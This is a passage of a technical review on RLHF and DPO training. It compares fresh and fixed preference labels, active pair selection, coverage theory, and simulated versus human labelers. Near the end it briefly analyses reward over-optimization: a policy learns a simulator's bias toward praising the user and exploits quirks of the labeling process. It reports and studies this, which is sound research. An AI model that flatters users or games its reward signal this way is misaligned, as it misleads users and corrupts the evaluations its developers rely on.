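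The remaining difference of 0.08 is hard to interpret. The fresh-label policy's responses were about 10% longer than those of multi-step RSO, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM is biased toward long responses. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 test prompts, the fresh-label policy beat DPO by 42 to 13, and multi-step RSO beat DPO by 37 to 24. This suggests a somewhat larger benefit from fresh labels, but with so few prompts the difference between the two results could easily be chance.

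The matched totals also exclude the validation-set scores from UltraRM that Xiong and colleagues used to choose the best DPO checkpoint. Choosing it this way strengthened the fixed-label baseline. In a real project, labelers would have to provide those scores.

Online training had a much larger lead on AlpacaEval in a later experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the online and offline labels weren't matched. UltraRM labeled the online model's responses over three rounds, while the offline baseline was trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 had labeled.

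### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a far larger effect. With fewer than 20,000 carefully chosen labels collected during training, they matched the results of more than 200,000 fixed labels. Their policy started as a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model, with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

They had 200,000 training prompts, covering writing, coding, math, science and other subjects, and used each prompt for one label. To make the two responses to a prompt differ, the policy sampled each token from the five it considered most likely. The simulated labeler drew each choice at random from its Bradley–Terry probability, so it sometimes picked the response with the lower reward, as a person might. (How well such a simulator predicts results with people is a separate question.)

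The trained policy and the starting model each answered 1,000 other prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. The win rate, which measures progress, is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer.

The experiment has four arms:

| Arm | Model that writes the labeled responses | When training uses the labels | Pair sent to the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
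| Offline | Starting model | After collecting all of them | Two random samples |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | After every 400 batches of 64 | Two random samples |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | The two out of 16 on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most |

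All four arms, including the offline one, train the policy on its own samples, scored by a reward model, so training on such samples can't explain the gap.

The offline and periodic arms update the policy in the same way, so comparing them gives the clearest test of freshness. The periodic arm did better, and Asghari and colleagues say that shorter rounds increase the benefit, so fresh labels seem to help in this setting. The online arm also changes how the policy learns, so its advantage is harder to attribute to freshness.

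### The affirmative nudge

For each pair of responses, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that one response, $y$, beats the other. The offline arm weights the update that makes $y$ more likely by $p-\tfrac12$. If $p=0.7$, it raises the probability of $y$ with weight 0.2 and lowers the probability of the other response with the same weight.

The online arm adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge:

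$$\Big(p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, for example, the weights in the previous case would become 0.25 for the better response and −0.15 for the worse one. The policy still learns which response is better, but training pushes it away from the worse one less strongly.

Both versions also have a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights. This limits how fast the policy changes. Because the penalty isn't tied to the starting model, it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from that model, so the two versions may finish at quite different distances from it.

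Without the nudge, the online policy improved for a while and then deteriorated badly. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and saving an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

Raising the probability of all of a policy's own random samples has no effect on average. Adding a constant can still have an effect here because the policy samples only from the five most likely tokens and the algorithm picks some pairs by their reward. The constant may help by keeping probability on the kind of text the policy already writes. Without it, lowering the probability of losing responses might move probability to text that no model has scored.

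Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from fresh labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than the online arm. This suggests that fresh labels are most useful when they train a reward model that can then score many other responses.

The online arm has fresher labels than the offline arm, but it also adds the nudge to the policy and additional training on the best and worst of 16 responses, as picked by the reward model. Asghari and colleagues tuned each arm by trial and error, but they didn't give the offline arm either addition. Some of the online arm's gain might therefore be available with fixed labels.

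### Choosing the pair that a label can settle

The information-directed arm uses the same learning method as the online arm but chooses more carefully which pair to send to the labeler. Its reward model adds 100 small networks, each of which estimates the reward separately. Each estimate is the sum of a fixed random component and a component trained on the labels. The estimates differ at first and converge where the labels provide enough evidence.

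For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm selects the pair with the largest variance in the predicted preference:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\,p(y\succ y'\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

Here $z$ identifies one of the 100 estimates. Suppose all 100 predict that $y$ has a 50% chance of winning. The average is 50% and the variance is zero, so the estimates all indicate a real tie, and a label would be little better than a coin flip. Now suppose half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%. The average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would give evidence about which half is right.

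In one example from the paper, the task is to decide whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", where the labeler's choice gives the reward model some information about the right answer.

The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's size. Their hidden layers don't seem to account for the gain, because adding such layers to the reward models of the other arms didn't help. The gap between the online and information-directed arms should therefore come mostly from the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues report a large improvement from this choice, which supports choosing pairs carefully when labels are already fresh. They didn't test the same selection method on a fixed pool of the starting model's responses,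 where it might also reduce the number of labels needed.

### What the tenfold gain compares

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed arm at 20,000 labels with the offline arm at more than 200,000. It includes the effects of fresher labels, the nudge, additional sampling and better-chosen pairs. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier papers on choosing informative comparisons reported gains of two to five times.

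The periodic arm can't show how much of the tenfold gain comes from freshness, because the paper claims that gain at 20,000 labels and each of the arm's rounds takes 25,600. At 20,000 labels, all its labels are still for the starting model's responses, as in the offline arm, so no arm has fresh labels without the other changes. The periodic arm does provide evidence about freshness at larger budgets, since it completes its seventh round at 179,200 labels.

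The ratio also depends on how slowly the offline arm improves, so a large saving in labels can correspond to a modest improvement in the model. Suppose each doubling of fixed labels adds one percentage point to the win rate. Ten times as many labels is about 3.3 doublings, so a method that is only 3.3 points better would have a ratio of 10. If each doubling added three points, the same ratio would require a lead of about 10 points.

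### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that the gain would reach 1,000 times at 1 million labels, which means matching 1 billion fixed labels. They fit a curve of this form to each method's win rate:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ is the number at which the fitted curve reaches a 50% win rate against the starting model. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%.

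Let $a_f,b_f$ be the values for fixed labels and $a_e,b_e$ those for the information-directed arm. To find the number of fixed labels $m$ that matches $n$ labels in the information-directed arm, set the two win rates equal:

$$\left(\frac{m}{a_f}\right)^{b_f}=\left(\frac{n}{a_e}\right)^{b_e}
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
m=a_f\left(\frac{n}{a_e}\right)^{b_e/b_f}$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the label efficiency ratio:

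$$\frac{m}{n}=C\,n^{\,b_e/b_f-1},\qquad C=a_f\,a_e^{-b_e/b_f}$$

Under this formula, the ratio stays constant if the two exponents are equal. If $b_e$ is larger, the ratio grows without limit as a power of the number of labels.

Asghari and colleagues don't give the fitted values, but the two ratios they report imply an approximate growth rate. From 20,000 to 1 million labels, the budget increases 50 times. If the ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, it increases 100 times, so

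$$\frac{b_e}{b_f}-1\approx\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 50}\approx 1.18$$

The exponent for the information-directed arm would then be about 2.2 times the exponent for the offline arm, which uses fixed labels. If a tenfold increase in labels halves the share of comparisons that the information-directed arm loses, the offline arm would need about a 150-fold increase to halve its own share.

Small errors in fitting the curves could greatly change the projected gain. The ratio would be about 70 at 1 million labels if it grew with an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1.18, and it would still be 10 if the two curves had the same exponent.

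The projection also goes far beyond the experiment, which had 200,000 training prompts and one label per prompt. The projected 1 million labels is at least five times the largest run, and the 1 billion fixed labels is at least 5,000 times. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If the information-directed arm levels off before then, the gain will be smaller. If errors in the reward model stop the offline arm from ever reaching the same win rate, the ratio will have no finite value. The measured tenfold gain is therefore much better supported than the projected thousandfold one.

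### Choosing which prompts need a label

One way to save labels is to send the labeler more informative pairs. Another is to skip prompts where the reward model already seems able to predict the preferred response. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested this second approach in *AERO* with three small models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, discarded its labels, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler.

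In AERO, the current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward estimates votes for the response it scores highest. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the disagreement on the prompt is

$$VE(x)=-\sum_j \hat p_j\log \hat p_j$$

This is zero if all 20 votes go to the same response and about 0.69 if two responses get 10 votes each. After each batch, AERO picks the threshold that best divides its prompts into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups. Only the high-disagreement group goes to the labeler. For the other group, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about, and the policy trains on that label too. The ensemble trains only on the labeler's choices, so it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

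AERO also chooses which pair of responses the labeler sees. It selects one reward estimate at random from the ensemble and takes the response that estimate scores highest. It then pairs that response with the one whose reward difference from it varies most across the ensemble. AERO excludes pairs that the estimates typically score as close to a tie, because labeling them would provide little information.

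The closest earlier method, SEA, has a similar ensemble and way of choosing pairs but doesn't select prompts by disagreement. In this experiment, it sent about 71% of its prompts to the labeler. Online DPO, the method of Guo and colleagues, labels two random responses to every prompt. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates at the end of training, with the number of labels in brackets:

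| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On Qwen, AERO used half as many labels as online DPO and scored 2.4 points higher. The size of that lead is uncertain because a 13% win rate on AlpacaEval has a standard error of up to 1.2 points, and Singhal and colleagues ran this test on only one online DPO model. AERO and SEA tied on the two Llama models, but AERO used 33% to 40% fewer labels.

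Every method in the table labels responses from the current policy. With no offline arm, the comparison doesn't test whether fresh labels beat fixed ones. The results show only that some ways of choosing fresh labels may be more efficient than others.

The label counts also exclude the preference data that had already trained PairRM, the model on which AERO and SEA build their ensembles. Online DPO has no reward model, so part of AERO and SEA's advantage may come from those older labels. The ensemble's own labels agreed with the labeler on 76% of 6,381 pairs, which is accurate enough to be useful for training the policy, and they didn't count toward the label budget.

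### Comparing disagreement with random choice

AERO might do well only because it mixes purchased labels with free ones. To test this, Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the labeler but picked them at random, keeping everything else the same. They ran the test on Llama 3.2 1B, not on Qwen, where AERO's lead on AlpacaEval was clearest.

Across three pairs of runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget, as measured by the reward model that also supplied the labels. It did better overall in each pair of runs. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong. The test also covers only the choice of prompts, because both versions chose their pairs of responses in the same careful way.

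Another experiment suggests that most of the collected labels added little. Singhal and colleagues replaced the automatic threshold with a fixed share of prompts to send to the labeler, starting with those that had the most disagreement. With a share of 15%, the policy reached a win rate of 66.2% against the starting model after 10,400 labels. With 65%, it used nearly four times as many labels (39,800) and reached 66.8%, only 0.6 points higher. The standard version of AERO reached about 64% with 27,000. Each fixed share had only one run, so the ranking of these results is unreliable.

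This makes the label savings over online DPO harder to interpret. If extra labels hardly help, online DPO may not have needed all of its 64,000 either. On Llama 3.2 1B, its AlpacaEval score was 10.2% at 38,400 labels and fell to 8.8% at 64,000. Comparing final checkpoints includes the last 25,600 labels in online DPO's total, even though they brought no improvement.

Choosing labels carefully also takes more computing. Over three runs on Llama 3.2 1B, AERO generated 3.84 million responses and used about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO generated 384,000 responses and used about 67 GPU-hours. But AERO collected only 81,800 labels, compared with 192,000 for online DPO.

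### Where exploration did not help

Some methods seek out unfamiliar responses to try to learn more from each label. COPO, for example, gives the policy a bonus for responses unlike earlier ones. Singhal and colleagues compared an adapted version of COPO with online DPO, using the same number of labels. COPO scored lower on Qwen (12.5% against 12.9%) and Llama 3 8B (38.9% against 40.5%), but higher on Llama 3.2 1B (11.1% against 8.8%). The adaptation changed how COPO generates and labels responses, so the original method might perform differently, but exploration evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement over random pairs.

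The result for AERO on Llama 3 8B also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the starting model scored 17.0% after adjustment for length and formatting. Training with online DPO gave 17.7%, AERO 17.2%, SEA 15.8% and COPO 15.1%, with overlapping margins of error. None of the four methods clearly improved on the starting model, even though all of them raised its AlpacaEval score by at least 9 points.

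## How coverage of good responses decides the outcome

Fresh labels helped a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Theorists attribute much of this variation to coverage, which is how often the labeled data contain the kinds of response a good policy would give. A fixed dataset that already contains plenty of such responses is enough. If it contains almost none, labeling more responses of the same sort adds little, while labeling an improved policy's responses can add much more.

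### The coverage coefficient

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a labeled response to prompt $x$ is $y$. If the starting model wrote all the labeled responses, $\mu$ is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio between its probabilities and those of the data:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 if the policy and the data have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy favors responses that are rare in the data. It is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the data could not contain.

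Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit on what any method can learn from $n$ fixed labels. Leaving out constants and the number of features, the worst-case error is at least about

$$\text{error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

Here $C$ describes how well the data cover the best policy, and the error is the distance between the learned policy's parameters and the best policy's. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. If $C$ is 100 times larger, reaching the same error takes 100 times as many labels.

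Suppose many users' questions contain a mistaken assumption, and the best kind of response corrects it. The starting model does this 0.1% of the time, and a good policy would do it half the time, so $C$ is 500. Among 10,000 fixed pairs from the starting model, about 20 contain a correction. Now suppose the developer labels 5,000 of those pairs, trains a policy that corrects the user 5% of the time, and collects the other 5,000 pairs from that policy. About 500 of the 10,000 pairs then contain a correction.

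Over both halves, 2.55% of the labeled responses correct the user, which lowers $C$ from 500 to about 20. The formula gives an error of about 0.22 for the fixed labels and 0.04 for the two rounds. Matching the lower error would take about 255,000 fixed labels, a label efficiency ratio of roughly 25.

The advantage nearly disappears if the starting model already corrects the user fairly often. If it does so 30% of the time, the policy after one round does so 60% of the time, and a good policy would do so 90% of the time, then 5,100 of the 10,000 fixed pairs contain at least one correction, compared with 6,750 if half the pairs come from the second round. The label efficiency ratio is only 1.5. Even that may be too high, because a pair in which both responses correct the user gives no evidence about whether labelers like corrections. The number of pairs with exactly one correction rises only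 from 4,200 to 4,500.

Fresh labels can also fail when good responses are extremely rare. If the starting model corrects the user once in 100,000 responses, the first 5,000 pairs have less than a 10% chance of containing a correction. Without one, the policy learns nothing about corrections from the first round, and the next round's pairs are probably no more likely to contain one. Fresh labels should therefore help most when good responses are rare but still common enough to appear in the first round.

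### What a fixed dataset has to cover

How much a fixed dataset must cover depends on how the developer uses it. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with PPO on the same fixed labels. They judge a policy by the PPO objective $J$, computed with the labeler's true rewards. They assume that the learned reward, which for DPO is implicit in the policy's log-ratios, has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the starting model's responses.

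The trained policy's shortfall is at most the average error in one prediction: how much better a response from the best policy is than one from the trained policy. The labels keep this error small only for pairs that the starting model writes. But if neither policy writes any response more than $C$ times as often as the starting model does, any given pair is at most $C^2$ times as likely as before. The mean squared error on the new pairs can then be at most $C^2$ times as large, and taking the square root gives

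$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\text{constant}\times C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

If the learned reward is typically off by 0.1 points, the right side is 0.3 times the constant when $C$ is 3 and 50 times the constant when $C$ is 500. The second bound is useless if rewards range over only a few points.

The bound has the same form for DPO and PPO, but $C$ has to hold for different sets of policies. DPO needs it to hold for every policy, a condition called global coverage, because its loss doesn't stop the policy from moving probability to unlabeled responses, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. Song and colleagues show that this can happen even when DPO learns the rewards of the labeled responses almost perfectly. If the implicit rewards of two covered responses are each 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy's probabilities for those two add up to about 90% ($e^{-0.1}$), and the other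 10% goes to a third response to which the starting model gives zero probability. The KL penalty for that response is infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity.

PPO avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ by moving away from the starting model, so its KL divergence from that model can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. The data then only have to cover policies within that distance. This is a weaker condition than global coverage, but it can still be demanding. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and the policy can make some responses nearly 500 million times ($e^{20}$) as likely as they were under the starting model.

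Song and colleagues assume a reward model fitted only to fixed labels, so their result supports on-policy samples, not fresh labels.

They also tested whether controlling the policy's distance from the reference model helps by itself. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, measured on the policy's own samples, which need no labels or scores. On TL;DR summaries, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. These are averages over three runs, and the smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the larger model.

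Xiong and colleagues need even less coverage because they subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the learned reward. Under this approach, called pessimism, a kind of response that labelers rarely saw gets a low score until enough labels support it. How far the resulting policy falls short of any other policy depends on how uncertain the reward estimates are for the other policy's responses. The dataset therefore only has to cover one good policy, not every policy that training might reach. One version of the method also guarantees a policy at least as good as a chosen reference policy, however poor the coverage. But pessimism provides no way to find out that a rare kind of response is good, and the theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

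### How repeated rounds improve coverage

Collecting labels in rounds can improve coverage without any special method for finding new responses. Kim and colleagues analyze a version of DPO that draws a new batch of $n$ pairs from the latest policy in each round and trains only on that batch. Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's parameters and the best policy's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient for any policy within distance $r$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the limit shrinks according to

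$$r_{k+1}^2\;\propto\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the best one writes responses that cover it better, so the next batch reduces the error further. The coefficient is never larger than $e^{2r}$. The table shows an illustrative calculation that uses this upper limit, with a starting distance of 3 and a batch size that makes $r_{k+1}^2=0.0056\,C(r_k)$:

| Fresh batches used | Limit on the distance | Coverage coefficient at that distance |
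|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

Four batches of fixed labels would reduce the limit only to 0.75, and reaching 0.08 would take about 330. Most of the improvement in coverage comes from the first two fresh batches. Once the coefficient is close to 1, another batch of the same size hardly helps. Kim and colleagues suggest using large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between.

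In general, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ fixed labels. If labels are collected in rounds, it takes on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ labels, whichever is larger, where $R$ is the limit on the starting distance. Poor coverage multiplies the number of fixed labels needed for any given error, but with rounds it mainly affects the number needed to get started. If $C=500$, $R^2=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expressions give 50,000 for fixed labels and about 1,700 for labels collected in rounds.

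These figures leave out large constants, so they aren't a guide to an actual labeling budget. The full condition for convergence includes a factor of $52e^{4}$ and, in a typical case, the square of the number of features. With 10 features and $C=500$, it requires more than 100 million labels per round. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best policy exactly. The first batch has to be at least about as large as $C$, which is the same problem as in the example where the correction never appears in the first 5,000 pairs.

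Responses carefully chosen before training could, in principle, provide much of the coverage instead. Kim and colleagues describe a set that spreads the labels across all the features. If half the responses in each of two rounds come from this set, the number of labels needed no longer depends on $C$. But finding the set requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for a language model.

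The experiments used ordinary rounds of DPO, and the gains were far smaller than the theory's largest ratios might suggest. Llama 3 8B Instruct started at 32.0% on AlpacaEval and reached 45.4% after three rounds with new responses and labels from a reward model. Three passes over fixed data gave 41.3%. The new rounds appear to have used about three times as many labels, whereas the theory compares methods by their total number of labels. A summarization experiment had the same imbalance because it compared five newly labeled rounds with five passes over the first round's data. The modest gain for Llama may also reflect good initial coverage, since Meta had already trained the model on preferences.

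### Whether the policy needs to explore

A learner that always follows its current best estimate might never try the responses that would correct that estimate. Many theoretical algorithms therefore explore by favoring responses whose value is uncertain. In each round of Xiong and colleagues' method, one response in a pair comes from the current best policy, and the source of the other depends on coverage. If the initial data cover good responses well, the other response comes from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. Otherwise, it comes from a second policy chosen to differ from the current best one in ways the data leave uncertain.

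This kind of exploration can succeed because each label on an unfamiliar pair makes similar pairs less uncertain, which limits how many highly uncertain pairs the method can encounter. A standard result that Xiong and colleagues use puts this limit at about four pairs per feature, under a common setting of the method's constants. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, but if a modest number of features determines their value, the labeler needs to see only a small fraction of them.

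Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that deliberate exploration isn't necessary. Their online algorithm takes one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, refits the preference model to all the labels so far, and uses the result without a bonus for uncertainty. After $T$ labels, its total shortfall grows only as $\log T$, whereas the usual lower limit without a KL penalty is $\sqrt{T}$.

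The KL penalty may make exploration unnecessary in the long run because it keeps every policy the algorithm might choose close to the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, no such policy can make a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the starting model does. The starting model therefore covers all of these policies to some extent. But the bound on the shortfall includes the same factor, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$, so exploration may still save many labels in a real project.

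In the same work, Wu and colleagues show that about $1/\varepsilon$ fixed labels are enough for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ if they cover the best policy. Online learning takes about as many labels, apart from a logarithmic factor, so any advantage it has must come from the factors that multiply $1/\varepsilon$. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that error, measured by KL divergence from the best policy, shrinks as $C/n$ for fixed labels and as $R^2/n$ for labels collected in rounds, once the batches are large enough. More data reduces both errors at the same rate, but poor coverage multiplies the error only for fixed labels.

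Another difficulty arises when labelers nearly always agree. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for online algorithms grow exponentially with the range of rewards. These bounds become useless when one response almost always beats another, which is common for language models. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that scores 10 points lower wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. The labels for such a pair are almost always the same, so they give little information about whether the difference is 8 points or 10. The paper presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, that avoids the exponential growth, which some researchers had suspected was unavoidable.

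This affects which fresh pairs are worth labeling. If every pair compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model, the current policy will eventually win almost every time as it improves. At a win rate of 95%, a label gives only about a fifth as much information about the difference in reward as it would for two equally good responses. Two responses from the current policy are usually closer in quality.

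### Moving the best response

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests the role of coverage by changing which responses earn the highest reward. It begins with a simple task in which each response is a sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the training algorithm has access to the exact reward. In one version, the starting policy rarely generates the tokens with the highest reward, while in the other, those tokens are among the ones it generates most often.

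All runs used the same total amount of data but differed in how often they drew new samples from the current policy. Frequent, small batches worked better in both versions. Training on older samples slowed learning considerably when the best tokens were rare, and much less when they were common. The runs used no reward model, so errors in the reward can't explain this result.

Three tasks with language models added a reward model learned from fixed preference data:

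| Task | Best response | Labeled responses | Effect of newer samples with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the starting model rarely writes | Similar to the starting model's | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Close to the average length of 203 | Similar to the starting model's | No significant difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% cut short, 5% ordinary | Faster learning, with larger gaps in the learned reward than in Min Length |

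Each update used 64 samples, and the number drawn at once varied from 64 to 256. With 256, the policy had changed three times before it used the last samples. Two other algorithms showed broadly the same pattern, though some runs were unstable. On AlpacaFarm, a more realistic instruction-following task, newer samples also gave higher rewards with both algorithms tested.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the sampler only every 10 steps did little harm on AlpacaEval, so the sensitivity here may be specific to these small models and tasks. Tajwar and colleagues found that reusing samples for several updates could be harmless or even helpful. PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of samples that no longer match the policy.

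The choice of loss also mattered more or less depending on where the best responses lay. DPO did much better than imitating the preferred responses in Min Length and Skew Length, but the two were similar in Mode Length. Running DPO on the policy's own samples gave the best results when the goal was short responses, but made little difference when it was average-length ones. Ordinary preference data may be closer to the case where the best responses are rare, since labelers often prefer longer responses than a starting model usually writes.

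In the language-model tests, a reward model fitted to the original data scored all the new samples. The tests are therefore good evidence that on-policy samples matter more when good responses are rare, but only indirect evidence about fresh labels. A preference about length is also unusually easy to extend beyond the data. A reward model trained to score 150 words above 200 will probably also score 20 words above 50. A reward model trained only on poor proofs is less likely to identify which of two proofs is correct. Tajwar and colleagues note that on-policy sampling in practice needs preference data with broader coverage than the starting model provides, and that they did not study the effect of reward model quality.

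### Where theory and experiment disagree

Coverage depends only on which responses are in the data, but the order in which the model trains on them also matters. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset had the same coverage as the online run that generated it, yet training on it produced a worse policy. The theorems don't account for this because they assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, where the order of the pairs makes no difference. In practice, training takes a limited number of steps, and the early ones affect the final policy.

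Covering one good policy isn't always enough either. When Tang and colleagues labeled pairs written entirely by a strong policy, training on them barely improved the starting model. The pairs covered good responses very well but included few of the starting model's ordinary responses, so they provided little evidence about what to avoid. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that losses like DPO's need global coverage. The two-stage account is also broadly consistent with the coverage explanation, because weaker models gained more from other models' responses than from their own.

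The theorems that require coverage of every possible response are far too pessimistic if taken literally. Suppose a trained policy makes each token in a 200-token response 10% more likely than the starting model does. The whole response becomes about 190 million times ($1.1^{200}$) as likely, so the coverage coefficient $C$ is at least that large. No dataset could be big enough to make up for that. Yet DPO came within a point of PPO on Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks, with about 60,000 labeled pairs in most of the datasets.

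This is probably because models learn about features that many responses share. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by features instead of exact wording, which can give a much smaller coefficient. Song and colleagues use a similar idea to explain how DPO can improve on every response in its data. For example, a starting model might write three summaries, of 100, 70 and 40 words, equally often, while the labels compare only the two longer ones and favor the 70-word summary. If the policy treats length as a single feature, learning that preference also makes the 40-word summary more likely. When the odds of 70 words over 100 reach $e$ to 1, the probability of the 40-word summary has risen from 33% to 67%, and that of the preferred 70-word summary has fallen to 24%.

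That is an improvement if labelers want the shortest summary. If they would find 40 words too short, the policy has moved most of its probability to a bad response, even though it fits the labels well. More comparisons between 70-word and 100-word summaries wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a small batch of new labels probably would, because the policy now writes the 40-word summary most of the time.

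## Whether simulated judges predict results with human labelers

Since 2023, most comparisons using equal numbers of fresh and fixed labels have used a model as the labeler. This makes hundreds of thousands of labels affordable, but a model may be more consistent than people and may favor different responses. Either difference could make fresh labels look more or less valuable than they would be with human labelers.

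### The closest test so far

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked in *AlpacaFarm* whether simulated labels lead to the same conclusions as human ones. They trained models with several methods on 10,000 pairs that people had labeled, then repeated the training with labels from prompted language models. The methods ranked in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That figure includes some existing models that they evaluated but did not train, and without those the correlation was 0.94.

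GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its labels were too consistent and could lead to results qualitatively different from those obtained with human labels, especially for over-optimization, in which a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while its responses get worse. To imitate human variability, Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated labelers from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

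Developers collect fresh labels largely to prevent over-optimization, so a simulated labeler that is too consistent could make fresh labels look less useful than they are. The experiment couldn't test this because all the training labels compared two responses from the starting model. It is also easier to rank methods correctly than to estimate how many fixed labels one fresh label is worth. The ranking would be the same if that number were 3 in simulation and only 1.2 with people.

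### Noise, grading and prompts

Simulations differ in whether the labeler makes mistakes, whether it also grades the final policy, and whether the grading uses new prompts:

| Experiment | Mistakes in the training labels | Grader | Prompts for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes, mostly on close pairs | The same simulator | 1,000 held-out prompts |
| Singhal and colleagues | None | The same reward model, plus GPT-4 models on two benchmarks | Held-out prompts |
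| Dubois and colleagues | Yes, including random reversals of 25% | The simulated labelers without the reversals, and people | 805 instructions from other datasets |

Singhal and colleagues list their labeler's perfect consistency as a limitation. It always picks the response with the higher score, however small the difference.

Using the same model to label and grade is probably a more serious problem. Suppose the simulator overrates responses that praise the user's question. As in the earlier praise example, fresh labels include many more pairs that differ in praise than fixed labels, so they are more likely to teach the policy this error. If the same simulator grades the result, the extra praise counts as an improvement. Some of the measured advantage of fresh labels could therefore come from fitting the simulator's mistakes more closely.

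The same problem can arise when the people who label the training data also grade the model. Ziegler and colleagues call this perilous because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by having people grade policies trained on a model's labels. Tang and colleagues used one model for both labeling and grading in their main comparisons, as did Xiong and colleagues.

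Singhal and colleagues checked whether AlpacaEval, which has a different judge, ranked their four methods in the same order as their own reward model. They compared the rankings at three stages of training for each of three models. The rank correlation was positive all nine times, ranging from 0.4 to 1. But with only four methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.4 or higher more than a third of the time.

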